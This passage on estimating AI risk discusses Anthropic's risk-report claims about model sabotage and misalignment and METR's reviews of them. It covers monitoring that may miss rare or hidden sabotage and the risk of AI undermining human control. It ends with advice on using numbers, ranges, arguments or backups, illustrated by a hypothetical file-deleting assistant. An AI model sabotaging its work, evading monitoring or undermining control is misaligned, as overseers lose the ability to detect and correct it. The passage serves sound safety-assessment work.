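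Several of the claims depend on one assumption, that the models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without Anthropic noticing. If that is wrong, the lack of observed sabotage is weaker evidence that the models are safe, and monitoring is less likely to stop sabotage. The argument is therefore itself open to common-cause failure, and multiplying the claims' probabilities of being wrong as if they were independent would understate the risk.

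METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

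In a fault tree for this kind of catastrophe, an AND gate would join a misaligned model, the ability to cause the harm, and safeguards that fail to stop it. METR's agreement rests mostly on the model's limited ability, but ability is likely to grow with each new model. Reaching the same conclusion about a more capable model would require much better evidence about its alignment and safeguards.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says it kept all its conclusions.

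METR had much more access for a later review of a different threat, AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Experience in use can partly support such a judgement. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the risk very low but not negligible, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against frequent, visible sabotage, but much weaker evidence against sabotage that is rare or hard to notice.

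### Choosing between a number, a range and an argument

A single number is reasonable when failures are common enough to count, the conditions are stable, and people agree on how to weigh the harms. For example, the hospital can estimate Model B's daily false alarms as a single number. A rough number can also be enough to compare two designs if both estimates share the same errors.

A range is better when the result depends on something that nobody has measured well. If the operator of the assistant knows only that between 1% and 50% of the checkers' misses have a common cause, users will lose a file to a wrong deletion between once in 25 years and once in 200 days. That whole range is acceptable to an operator who could tolerate one such loss a month, but an operator who could tolerate only one a year needs to find out how often the checkers fail together. For new or very rare AI risks,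 Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude.

Sometimes even a band would be little more than a guess, because analysts don't know the main routes to harm or can't test whether a safeguard would work. Cotra (2026) treats the risk of losing control of AI as such a case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify. Giving a written argument is more honest than giving a number here, provided that the argument includes the evidence and a statement of what would overturn it. Anthropic could, for instance, argue that its models aren't capable enough to cause this harm, name tasks they can't yet do, and commit to withdrawing the argument once a model completes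 them.

Engineers can also remove a route to harm instead of estimating its probability. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with fixed requirements for the worst events. The assistant's operator could keep a copy of every file for 30 days and give the assistant no access to the copies. The operator could then recover a wrongly deleted file during that time, even if both checkers missed the error. This would require testing the permissions and the backups instead of estimating β.
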